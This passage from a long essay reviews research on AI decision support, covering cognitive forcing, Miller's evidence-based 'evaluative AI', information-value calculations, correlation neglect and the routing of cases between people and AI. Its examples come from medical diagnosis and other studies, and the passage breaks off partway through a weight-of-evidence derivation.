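Another way to make people think is to give them an incomplete explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues proposed partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasons so that the user has to work out the rest. For example, a system for skin lesions might outline the suspicious areas and leave the dermatologist to name what she sees in each. In a review of this work, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that such designs have reduced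 overreliance.

Partial explanations deliberately add work, which seems to contradict the view that explanations should be easy to check. In the maze studies, people who had to trace a route from written directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it drawn, so extra work made overreliance worse.

The difference may lie in whether people can avoid the work. Someone with a list of directions could ignore it and accept the suggested exit without penalty. Forcing designs are meant to remove that option or make it less attractive. A participant who has to wait 30 seconds saves no time by not thinking, and one who has to answer first has already done the thinking when the advice arrives. If this is right, a design should make quick acceptance harder and checking easier. A partial explanation makes quick acceptance harder only if people feel they need the missing part, since a dermatologist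 who is content with the word "melanoma" can ignore a partial explanation as easily as a full one.

### Questions about an AI's plan

All the designs described so far deal with a single answer, but language models now also write long documents, often after showing the user a plan of their steps. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people questions about the plan would help them notice its faults. Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including a summary of product reviews and meeting minutes. Every participant saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate fault (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

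Participants read the plan and draft, then went through one of four conditions before they wrote their feedback:

- one group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed in order to include it;
- one group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed;
- one group answered both kinds of question;
- one group just clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers counted participants as overrelying if they accepted a faulty plan or draft in their feedback. This happened least often in the group that looked for assumptions and most often in the group that imagined a step failing, a statistically significant difference. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance. But no group differed significantly from the people who just clicked the button. The experiment is therefore evidence that asking about assumptions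 works better than asking people to imagine a failure, but it doesn't show whether either works better than asking no question.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, exactly reverses the order of the groups in the unadjusted results. The assumptions group now has the lowest accuracy of the four, at 33%, compared with 52% for the group with no questions and 58% for the group that imagined a step failing. Participants were less accurate on the faulty plans in the unadjusted data but more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis.

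The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counts wrong judgements as right and vice versa. In that case the assumptions group would be the most accurate, at 67% compared with 48% for the group with no questions. Even then, that difference is highly significant in one published test (p = 0.002) but not significant in the other, which corrects for the number of comparisons (p = 0.33). The paper is a preprint, and until its authors clear this up, it offers little evidence for or against forcing.

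### Which results repeat

Cognitive forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong advice in both the meal and the X-ray experiments, though in the meal experiment the reduction was clear only for choosing the ingredient. It did not clearly improve overall accuracy in either experiment. Earlier experiments in which people decided before seeing the advice, all with laypeople, had similarly mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen that found a slight improvement in performance, and one of their own that found no difference in accuracy or in how closely people followed the advice.

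The evidence that need for cognition affects who benefits has not been replicated. Ghosh and colleagues measured the same trait and tested whether the effect of their questions depended on participants' traits and experience with AI. Letting the effect vary with these factors did not significantly improve their statistical model, and this result is the same whichever way round accuracy is coded. However, their questions about writing are very different from a 30-second wait, so the trait might still matter for other designs.

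There is somewhat better evidence that people dislike being forced to think first, but the dislike varies. The radiologists who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, against 36% in the other group. They also rated it much lower for speed (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7), although they had taken no longer. In the writing experiment, people who answered both kinds of question found them more helpful than people who answered only one kind, and all four groups reported about the same overall mental effort. An extra step may annoy an expert who has just finished a diagnosis more than it annoys someone who doesn't know where to start on a long draft.

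These reactions matter more if people use a system every day. Researchers have mostly tested such designs within single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. The X-ray study was only slightly longer, with two sessions of 20 images each, but the two groups' opinions of the AI had already begun to diverge. The groups differed by less than ten percentage points in how often they found it useful on the first five images, and by as much as 30 on the last five.

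## The view that AI should supply evidence and leave out the recommendation

Miller opens his case against recommendations by comparing two hypothetical advisers, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgement. When you face a difficult decision, Bluster recommends an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never recommends an answer. When an audience of over 100 people chose between them during a talk, only three preferred Bluster.

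The vote is weak evidence, since the descriptions favor Prudence and nobody in the audience had to do the extra thinking that Prudence's approach requires. But most AI advice resembles Bluster's. If a system tells a dermatologist "melanoma" and she finds its explanation unconvincing, it gives her little more help, and none in assessing a diagnosis of her own.

Miller thinks recommendations do harm by taking control away from the decision maker, because the system chooses which option she gets information about. He thinks they also encourage fixation, in which a person looks for evidence to support one option and neglects the rest. The X-ray study by Fogliato's group gives some support to the point about fixation, because its red triangles swayed radiologists despite adding almost nothing to the probabilities.

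Miller therefore proposes evaluative AI, also called hypothesis-driven support. The tool gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without necessarily recommending one.

### How people work out what is wrong

The proposal rests on a view of how people make good decisions. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the term abductive reasoning for forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how likely each one is. In Miller's summary, a person

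- notices something surprising;
- guesses at possible causes;
- looks for evidence that supports or undermines each guess, which may suggest new ones;
- settles, perhaps provisionally, on the cause that fits best;
- reopens the question if new evidence turns up.

A dermatologist examining a dark spot treats the possible diagnoses as hypotheses. If a classifier then outputs "melanoma", she also has to explain why it did so. A heatmap helps her with that, but Miller wants tools that help her investigate the spot itself.

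He builds his proposal on Data/Frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed from studies of experts. A frame is a person's working account of what is going on, and data are her observations and what she infers from them. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, define making sense of a situation as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The frame guides what people notice, and what they notice can lead them to extend, question or replace the frame.

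Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* retells Klein's example of a nurse caring for a premature baby who seemed to be doing well. The monitors showed nothing wrong, but the baby was unusually limp. Over the next few hours, the nurse noticed that the baby's skin was turning grey and that food was staying in her stomach. The nurse considered whether the baby was fine or had an infection, and laboratory tests later confirmed an infection. According to Commoncog, people build a frame from at most three or four observations, and a mistaken frame is harder to recover from the earlier it forms. If so, a wrong recommendation may do the most harm when people see it before anything else.

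Experts also seem to handle awkward evidence differently. Sieck and colleagues gave army officers scenarios to interpret, including reports from Bosnian refugee camps in which an unsolved sewage problem led to an outbreak of cholera. Experts were much more likely than novices to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit, though the samples were small, with six experts and six novices in the first experiment.

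### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

Miller's main evidence that people should test an early idea comes from Rudolph's *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003), a study of how anaesthetists in training handled simulated emergencies. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the case that 39 of them faced. Each doctor took over the anaesthesia of a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out and whose blood oxygen was falling. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little of the paralysing drug could have explained the falling oxygen, but some of the evidence contradicted each of these diagnoses. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube.

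The doctors fell into four groups:

| Group | Doctors | Diagnoses considered (average) | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis (average) | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonds | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated doctors settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it. The vagabonds jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any thoroughly. The adaptive doctors worked through several steps of the standard treatment for a diagnosis, which let them rule some diagnoses out. Miller concludes that keeping an open mind works little better than fixation, and that the best decisions come from people who jump to a conclusion and then look for evidence against it.

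The figures fit the second half of that advice better than the first. Adaptive doctors considered more diagnoses than fixated ones, so they did not succeed by sticking to fewer ideas. They did follow their ideas further, but that was part of the group's definition, and a doctor who has found the right diagnosis also has more reason to keep pursuing it. The figures don't show whether any doctor deliberately looked for negative evidence.

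The largest group of doctors failed because they considered many diagnoses and tested none of them properly. Leaving out a recommendation might prevent some fixation, but it would not help these doctors. Evidence against each diagnosis might help if it let them rule some out. Some attachment to an idea may even be useful. Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of the doctors' behaviour. In the model, a favoured diagnosis becomes more convincing because the doctor gives less weight to new signs. They concluded that such self-reinforcing processes, usually thought harmful, are essential to solving these problems, presumably because they keep a doctor on one diagnosis long enough to test it.

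Every test or treatment also gave the doctors new information about the patient. A tool that sorts what is already in a photograph and a set of notes can't do that, so the study supports the way of reasoning Miller recommends more than it supports his kind of tool.

### Evidence about a skin lesion

Miller illustrates evaluative AI with a prototype for the decision our dermatologist faces. The screen shows a photograph of the lesion, its location and a note that it itches, bleeds and has changed colour. Beside these, the tool lists seven diagnoses and puts the three likely ones in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). Miller admits that a real tool would be unlikely to shortlist these three together, because actinic keratosis is quite different from the other two.

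The dermatologist chooses which diagnosis to explore. When she opens basal cell carcinoma, one column lists the evidence for it: the lesion is on the back, it has a certain colour, it is scarred and it sometimes bleeds. The other column lists the evidence against it: the asymmetric shape, the itching and the recent change of colour. If she then opens melanoma, the asymmetry and the change of colour should move to the first column, since both are well-known warning signs. She combines the evidence with her own knowledge and makes the diagnosis.

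He suggests several variations. The tool could show similar past cases as evidence, or let the dermatologist select the observations she thinks important and show which diagnoses they support. It could also show nothing until she has answered, then intervene if it disagrees strongly enough. The last version resembles the design in which people decide first and then see a recommendation, so evaluative AI can still include the machine's opinion.

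The prototype differs from a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?" In slides for a 2024 talk, Miller uses the example of a program that identifies small creatures by their features. In his table, flies and beetles both have six legs and two wings, but a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two. If someone asks why the program chose "fly" rather than "beetle", the number of eyes is a good answer because it leaves out the features the two share.

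A contrastive explanation is short and relevant, but it gives only the evidence for the program's choice. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" and the dermatologist asks why it isn't basal cell carcinoma. The explanation would mention the lesion's asymmetry and change of colour, but not the scarring, which supports basal cell carcinoma. It also wouldn't help her compare basal cell carcinoma with actinic keratosis, because the classifier recommended neither. Evaluative AI would let her compare any two diagnoses and see the evidence on both sides.

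### Five kinds of support

Miller compares his proposal with the alternatives on six criteria. He derives five of them from a list of issues that arise in any decision, by the decision researchers Yates and Potworowski. Good support should help people find or narrow down their options, see the possible outcomes, judge which are likely, work out how much those outcomes matter to the people affected, and make trade-offs. Miller adds that people should understand how the tool works and when it fails. "Partly" in the table mostly means that the tool helps only with the option it recommends.

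| Kind of support | Options | Outcomes | Likelihood | Values | Trade-offs | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Recommendation with explanation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Recommendation from a simple, readable model | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive forcing | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
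| Evaluative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The table compares what each kind of support is meant to do, not how well people decide with it. By that standard, explained recommendations would also have looked good in 2016. Some of the marks for evaluative AI are generous. The prototype shows the dermatologist evidence about whichever diagnosis she opens, but not why four others aren't in bold, so she may not understand when the tool fails. No kind of support helps with values, although the decision to remove a mole depends on how someone weighs cutting out a harmless one against missing a melanoma.

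Miller gives cognitive forcing some credit for making people consider their options before they see an answer. But he still counts it as Bluster's method, except that "Bluster pauses before stating their opinion". After the pause, the person gets an argument for one option and no help with any other. The meal experiment supports this criticism, since the AI's suggestions were no use to participants who had rejected its ingredient.

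Fok and Weld classify evaluative AI as a form of cognitive forcing, because people have to stay active in making the decision when they aren't given a single recommendation. They expect any gain in accuracy to take more time or effort or leave people less satisfied, as it usually does with cognitive forcing.

The disagreement is partly about words. Fok and Weld classify evaluative AI by its effect on the person, while Miller classifies it by the information it provides and who chooses the options. But the two classifications suggest different experiments. If evaluative AI works only because it makes people think, a tool that withholds its recommendation and offers no evidence should do equally well. If the evidence matters, people should do better when they have it, particularly when the answer the AI rates highest is wrong.

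The two sides agree more about the purpose of decision support. In his 2024 slides, Miller equates it with verification, which is also what Fok and Weld want from explanations. Fok and Weld want people to be able to check the AI's answer, while Miller wants people to be able to check their own. Neither check can be conclusive for our lesion.

### When a shortlist becomes a recommendation

Miller accepts that showing a probability for every option may make people fixate on the most probable one, just as a recommendation does. He therefore suggests that a tool could highlight every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, and perhaps hide the numbers. In symbols, the tool highlights a diagnosis $h$ if

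$$p_{\max} - p(h) \le t$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability the classifier gives to $h$, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability it gives to any diagnosis, and $t$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose $t$ is 0.3. If the classifier gives melanoma 0.40, basal cell carcinoma 0.30, actinic keratosis 0.15 and every other diagnosis 0.05 or less, the tool highlights three diagnoses, as in the prototype. If it instead gives an ordinary mole 0.95 and melanoma 0.05, the tool highlights only "mole", and a single diagnosis in bold is a recommendation. The rule therefore produces recommendations when the classifier is most confident, including when it is wrong. Here it also leaves out melanoma, even though a 5% chance of melanoma may be reason enough to cut the lesion out.

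A designer could take the seriousness of each disease into account, which would fit Miller's view that how to present options depends on the context. But if the tool puts melanoma in bold whenever there is even a small chance of it, it will do so for a great many harmless moles, and dermatologists may stop noticing the bold.

Even a shortlist of three can mislead the dermatologist. She is less likely to open the other four diagnoses, and if one of those is right, she may miss it for much the same reason that people accept a wrong recommendation. The columns can also reveal what the tool would have recommended, for example when six of seven observations favour melanoma and only two favour anything else. A shortlist probably reduces fixation when several diagnoses are plausible, which is also when a single recommendation is least reliable. It helps much less when the classifier gives one diagnosis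 a high probability.

### Why would anyone read the evidence?

People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, which Miller calls "a very real risk". In one of his own studies, expert board-game players often didn't engage with an AI assistant's recommendations, and explanations didn't help because the players mostly ignored those as well. Miller argues elsewhere that experiments with laypeople may exaggerate how little attention people pay to explanations, but that concern doesn't apply to this study because the players were experts.

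He replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows the way they naturally reason, whereas a recommendation interrupts that reasoning. A dermatologist who is already considering basal cell carcinoma has a reason to open the evidence on that diagnosis, and may find it more interesting than a defence of someone else's answer. This is plausible, but people can still leave relevant evidence unread. Tschandl's participants, for example, opened fewer of the similar images as time went on.

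Leaving out the recommendation stops the dermatologist from accepting an answer without thinking. But she can still ignore the tool and go with her first impression, which is a serious loss if the AI is much more accurate than she is. She may also open only the diagnosis she favours and take the first column as confirmation. The second column makes this harder, but she doesn't have to read it.

Miller argues that evaluative AI reduces both overreliance and under-reliance because there is no recommendation to follow or reject. That is almost true by the usual definitions, so it isn't much of an achievement. People can still trust bad evidence or dismiss good evidence, and researchers would have to measure the accuracy of people's decisions to detect this. Making people less fixed on one answer may not lead them to a better one, and it didn't when Bansal's group explained two answers instead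 of one. Those participants also saw a recommendation, though, so the result isn't a direct test of Miller's proposal.

Weighing the evidence can also take more effort. With seven observations and three highlighted diagnoses, the dermatologist has up to 21 pieces of evidence to consider, compared with one diagnosis and its explanation. Miller agrees that evaluative AI is unlikely to be less demanding than a recommendation, although it can still save work compared with having no support, by narrowing the options and putting the most important evidence first. He also cites an experiment by Pfaff and colleagues in which people who could explore their options visually made faster and more accurate decisions.

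Still, he expects experiments to repeat the pattern found with cognitive forcing, in which people prefer designs that require less effort but make worse decisions with them. He thinks better decisions may require designs that people like less. The audience voted overwhelmingly for Prudence, but his prediction suggests that many of them would go back to Bluster when they were busy.

### When to use it, and what is "dead"

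Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that have medium or high stakes, that a person is ultimately accountable for, and that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring the options. He thinks an adviser that makes recommendations may be better when the stakes are low, time is short, or an organisation has to make many decisions.

The case for control is strongest when someone is accountable for the decision. A doctor who has to defend a diagnosis needs to know why she rejected the alternatives, and Miller wants tools to record these reasons, including evidence that the machine did not have. But the patient's main interest is in getting the right diagnosis, and Miller's conditions leave out how accurate the AI is compared with the person. Vaccaro's group found that when an AI is more accurate than the people using it, they tend to do worse with it than it does alone. If a classifier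 is much better than a dermatologist at combining the evidence, it may be a mistake to show her only the evidence.

His own examples don't fit the conditions very well either. The doctors in the operating room had little time, and a dermatologist may examine many lesions in a day. She might use evaluative AI only for the few she is unsure about, though that would not protect her when she is confident but wrong.

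Miller's claim that explainable AI is "dead" applies only to the practice of making a recommendation and then justifying it, and only for some kinds of decision. His 2024 slides list three assumptions behind this practice that he considers false: that people look to the machine for recommendations, that they look to it for explanations, and that their intuition needs overriding. He still sees a use for explanations in regulating AI systems and in scientific discovery, and he regards evaluative AI as a form of explainable AI. Evidence should still be contrastive, selective, interactive and about causes, as explanations between people are.

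He also keeps most of the existing methods as ways to produce evidence, including feature importance and similar cases. Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, have since built and tested a tool based on another method, weight of evidence. LIME, for instance, could calculate weights for each of the seven diagnoses, and the tool could list the positive ones in the first column and the negative ones in the second. But these weights show what influenced the classifier, which may not be evidence about the disease. If the classifier has relied on surgical ink, a tool that lists the ink as "irregular dark colour" will hide the mistake.

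## The view that explanation is the wrong thing to improve

Miller would change what the tool shows the dermatologist. Other researchers would first ask whether she and the classifier each have information the other lacks. If both rely on the same signs in the same photograph, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and no explanation will supply the missing information. But she can also feel the lesion and ask how long it has been there, while the classifier was trained on thousands of other images. If these sources lead to different mistakes, the two together may do better than either alone.

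*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a second source can add. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each recognise 70% of the people who have it and wrongly suspect it in 1% of those who don't. If either one assesses a patient alone and suspects the disease, the patient has only a 6.5% chance of having it, because healthy people are so much more common. But if both suspect it in the same patient and they rely on different evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment.

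### What a forecast is worth to someone who can see the sky

Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and their colleagues have turned this idea into a calculation that researchers can make before they test an AI's advice on anyone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the decision to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss.

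Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and the sky is cloudy on 40 of the rainy days and 10 of the dry ones. Someone who goes by the sky carries an umbrella only when it is cloudy. She carries it needlessly on ten days and gets wet on ten, at a total cost of 1,500. Now she also gets a forecast based on air pressure. It too is right on 80% of days, and its mistakes are unrelated to the sky.

| Sky | Forecast | Rainy days | Dry days | Best decision |
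|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Rain | 32 | 2 | Carry |
| Cloudy | Dry | 8 | 8 | Carry |
| Clear | Rain | 8 | 8 | Carry |
| Clear | Dry | 2 | 32 | Leave |

The forecast changes her best decision only on the 16 clear days when it predicts rain. Without it, she would leave the umbrella at home and get wet on eight of those days, losing 800. With it, she carries the umbrella on all 16 days and doesn't need it on eight, losing 400, so the forecast is worth 400 to her. An equally accurate forecast computed from the sky alone would be worth nothing to her, since she can already see the sky.

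In general, the value of new information $V$ to someone who already makes decisions $D$ is

$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

where $R$ is the best payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. Here that is −1,100 minus −1,500, or 400. The answer depends on what each mistake costs. If getting wet cost only 50, even the pressure forecast would be worth nothing. When it disagrees with the sky, rain is exactly as likely as not, so she would have no reason to change her mind.

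### What an explanation can add

*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Hullman and Berk Ustun, applies the same reasoning to explanations. A program computes a heatmap from the photograph and the classifier's output. An ideal decision-maker who already had both would gain nothing from the heatmap, because it contains no information about the lesion that isn't already in them. The paper proves this for any explanation computed from the case and the prediction. If an explanation helps a real person, she must not have been making full use of the information she already had.

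Explanations can still help real people, who fall short of the ideal decision-maker. A highlighted path helped people solve large mazes, even though an ideal solver would need only the maze itself. The ideal decision-maker also knows how often each pattern in a photograph goes with melanoma. No dermatologist knows this exactly, but similar past cases may teach her some of it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that explanations can help people in this way. They recommend estimating three quantities in order:

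- how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from all the information about each case;
- how much of that gain people miss when they decide without the explanation;
- how much the explanation actually improves people's decisions.

There is little point in testing an explanation if even ideal use of the available information would barely improve decisions. One study estimated this possible gain from hospital records, for a simplified decision about whether to take a tissue sample from a patient. Ideal use of the records improved the payoff by about 25% over the best decision made without any information about the patient, so there was room for an explanation to help. Explanations that showed similar past cases contained more of the useful information than those that showed feature importance, but every type contained far less than the full records, so a doctor would still have to study the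 patient.

### House prices and faked videos

Guo's group also tested whether the calculation predicts which AI will help people most. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them under names such as "Feature X". One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-fact AI's data so that both AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors just over 14%.

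The researchers calculated that the six-fact AI could add more than twice as much to people's own estimates as the four-fact AI, but it reduced their average error only slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. Ordinary feature importance made no clear difference to people who used the six-fact AI. When the researchers also highlighted the facts that gave the AI's estimate most of its extra value, the reduction grew from about 6.0 to 6.9 points. With the four-fact AI, people who saw such highlights reduced their error by only 5.3 points, less than the average for that AI.

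The calculation ranked the two AIs correctly, but it poorly predicted how much people would gain from each. The best result came from an explanation designed around the knowledge people lacked, so the experiment supports starting from the decision more than it supports giving up on explanations. The researchers had created that gap in knowledge themselves, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

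They also analysed existing data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have got from all the available information. People's own judgements contained about 15%, and their judgements with the AI's help about 30%, so they had apparently left more than half of the AI's information unused. The analysis also found that people often overlooked a flickering face, which an explanation could point out.

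All these values describe what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an early version of the method, acknowledges this limitation. The values can show that people are missing useful information, but not whether any design will get them to use it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse an AI's information as well as ignore it. In the rare disease example, suppose the AI bases its answer on the same test result as the doctor. If both flag a patient, the AI has added nothing and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence will think the chance is 83.1%, a mistake called correlation neglect. Alex Moehring, who has studied how radiologists use AI predictions, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people in his research fail to account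 for the overlap between their own information and the AI's.

Amin's group express the effect of AI assistance as a difference:

$$\text{gain} = \text{value of the AI's new information} - \text{loss from misusing it}$$

When the loss is larger, people do worse with the AI than without it. The researchers define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, if the overlap is below one half, the AI improves even the decisions of someone who ignores the overlap completely. Above one half, a weak AI makes that person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one adds enough to make up for counting the shared evidence twice. In the case they graph, complementary performance is impossible when the overlap is above 75%, however capable the AI is.

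The same researchers, most of them at MIT, then applied a version of the model to real data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They used records of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 times the weight that an ideal decision-maker would have, and GPT-4o would have been more accurate on its own.

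The main problem in these data was therefore too little trust. The records contained too little overlap for the researchers to estimate well whether people noticed it, so the study doesn't establish that anyone counted evidence twice. In the model, low trust even gives some protection. Someone who ignores overlap can lose accuracy by using an AI only if

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the overlap and $\beta$ is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, with 1 as full trust. At full trust, the danger begins at an overlap of one half. At a weight of 0.285, it begins at about 86%.

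Kong and colleagues calculated that better-adjusted trust would add about 2.6 points to people's accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The 2.6 points come from a simulation, although Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora o empeora una decisión humana* (2026) presents them as a test result. According to the same article, an interface could warn people when the AI's reasoning overlaps with their own. Such a warning would also be a kind of explanation, but about the person and the AI together rather than the AI alone.

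### Sending each case to the person or the system

Another option is to let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and pass the rest to a person, instead of asking people to combine its opinion with their own. For this, its confidence should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Showing people a calibrated score can also help if most of the AI's mistakes are among its low-confidence answers and people can do better on those. Both conditions seem to have held for Bansal's beer reviews, but people in Zhang's income experiment did no better than the AI on its low-confidence cases.

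If an AI passes a share $r$ of cases to people, overall accuracy changes by

$$r\,(h - a)$$

where $h$ is people's accuracy on those cases and $a$ is the AI's. People can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a set of cases in which people outperformed an AI that was more accurate overall. People and an AI that could search the web checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The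 researchers see this as a way for people to help supervise AI systems that are generally more capable than people.

The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. It also required an average of 5.5 people per sentence, and individuals were less accurate than the majority. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see search results and quotations that the AI had found. Adding the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as people became more practised.

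Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a harder mix of tasks, including specialist knowledge, questions about long texts and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Sending some cases to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

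People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence poorly predicted which items these were. Even on the items where it was least confident, the AI was right more often than people (37.7% against 28.4%), the reverse of the fact-checking result. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet people and the AI made different mistakes on some of those tasks. In one set, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Routing by type of threat instead of confidence might therefore work.

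### Two answers, or smaller questions

The participants in that study were members of the public, not specialists, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance could make them more useful on 191 low-confidence items. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 items set aside for testing, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

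The researchers attribute the difference to overreliance, but the difference rests on few items, since 17.4 points is about eight of the 46 that the AI got right and 5.3 points is about four of the 76 it got wrong. People also did no worse, on average, where the AI was wrong, so these figures show that its help was uneven rather than harmful. The researchers' closer reading of the answers gives better evidence of overreliance. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

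In the other condition, the AI broke each question into an average of nearly nine smaller ones. People answered the parts where the AI's confidence was below 80%, and the AI assembled the final answer. This should work when the parts are independent and a person can answer some of them better than the AI can. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required a web search.

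It did not improve on the deception tasks, because the AI broke the wrong question into parts. When it had to judge whether another AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening. On another set of specialist science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, but only about 15 of these questions were among the low-confidence items, so a few answers could account for most of the drop.

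Xu's group report that splitting up the questions helped no more on items the AI got right than on others. They suggest this is because people answered the parts without seeing the AI's answers. But they describe a method in which people did see its proposed answers, so the reason is unclear. When the researchers combined each form of help with routing, accuracy over all the test items was nearly identical, at 69.3% with two answers and 69.2% with smaller questions.

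### What the person is there for

Defenders of explanations can object that routing succeeds partly by removing people from most decisions. The AI alone decided 85% of the sentences in the fact-checking study, and between 93% and 99% of the items in the study by Xu's group. That may be acceptable for checking sentences, but a doctor has to answer for every diagnosis she signs. *ComplLLM* (2026) gives legal and ethical accountability as a reason for studying AI-assisted decisions. A patient can't learn why she needs surgery from a classifier's confidence of 97%, even though that confidence may be a good reason to rely on the classifier.

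This objection is weaker if the doctor approves whatever the classifier recommends, because she is then accountable in name only. One compromise is to let people choose which cases to hand over to the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied delegation in question-answering games with 23 people and 16 AI agents. The AI agents outperformed the human teams, but the paper reports that collaborating helped further. Its recommendations include better calibration and clear evidence, so that people can make informed choices about when to use the AI.

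Explanations also have uses that experiments on reliance do not measure. The students in the wolf experiment used them to discover that a classifier relied on snow. An engineer who finds such a fault can fix it before anyone uses the classifier, a benefit that experiments that test a finished system do not capture. An auditor may need to know whether a bank's model relies on something the law forbids, and a rejected applicant may want to dispute the reasons for the decision.

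The proof that an explanation adds nothing assumes that the reader already has the model's inputs and prediction, so it does not cover the applicant, who may not know which facts the bank used. It also does not cover the auditor, who is asking about the model, because the proof concerns what an explanation reveals about the case.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman would apply their method to these uses as well, since it requires only a question with a right answer and a person who is unsure of that answer. For example, researchers could test whether explanations help engineers tell if a classifier relies on surgical ink. The method fits the applicant's situation less well, because she may be owed reasons whether or not they make decisions more accurate.

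## Does leaving out the recommendation lead to better decisions?

The umbrella example showed how much a forecast is worth to someone making a decision. A tool that gives evidence instead of a recommendation needs a different measure, one that shows how strongly each finding counts for or against a particular diagnosis. Le and colleagues used a statistical measure called weight of evidence.

### How a tool weighs evidence

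The weight of a piece of evidence $e$ for a hypothesis $h$ is

$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

This fraction is called a likelihood ratio. If a finding is four times as common among melanomas as among other lesions, its ratio for melanoma is 4. The weight is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis, negative when the evidence counts against it, and zero when the evidence makes no difference.

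It also allows the tool to add weights together. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $h$ after seeing the evidence as $P(e \mid h)\,P(h)/P(e)$, and the same rule applies to "not $h$". Dividing one by the other removes $P(e)$, and taking logarithms gives

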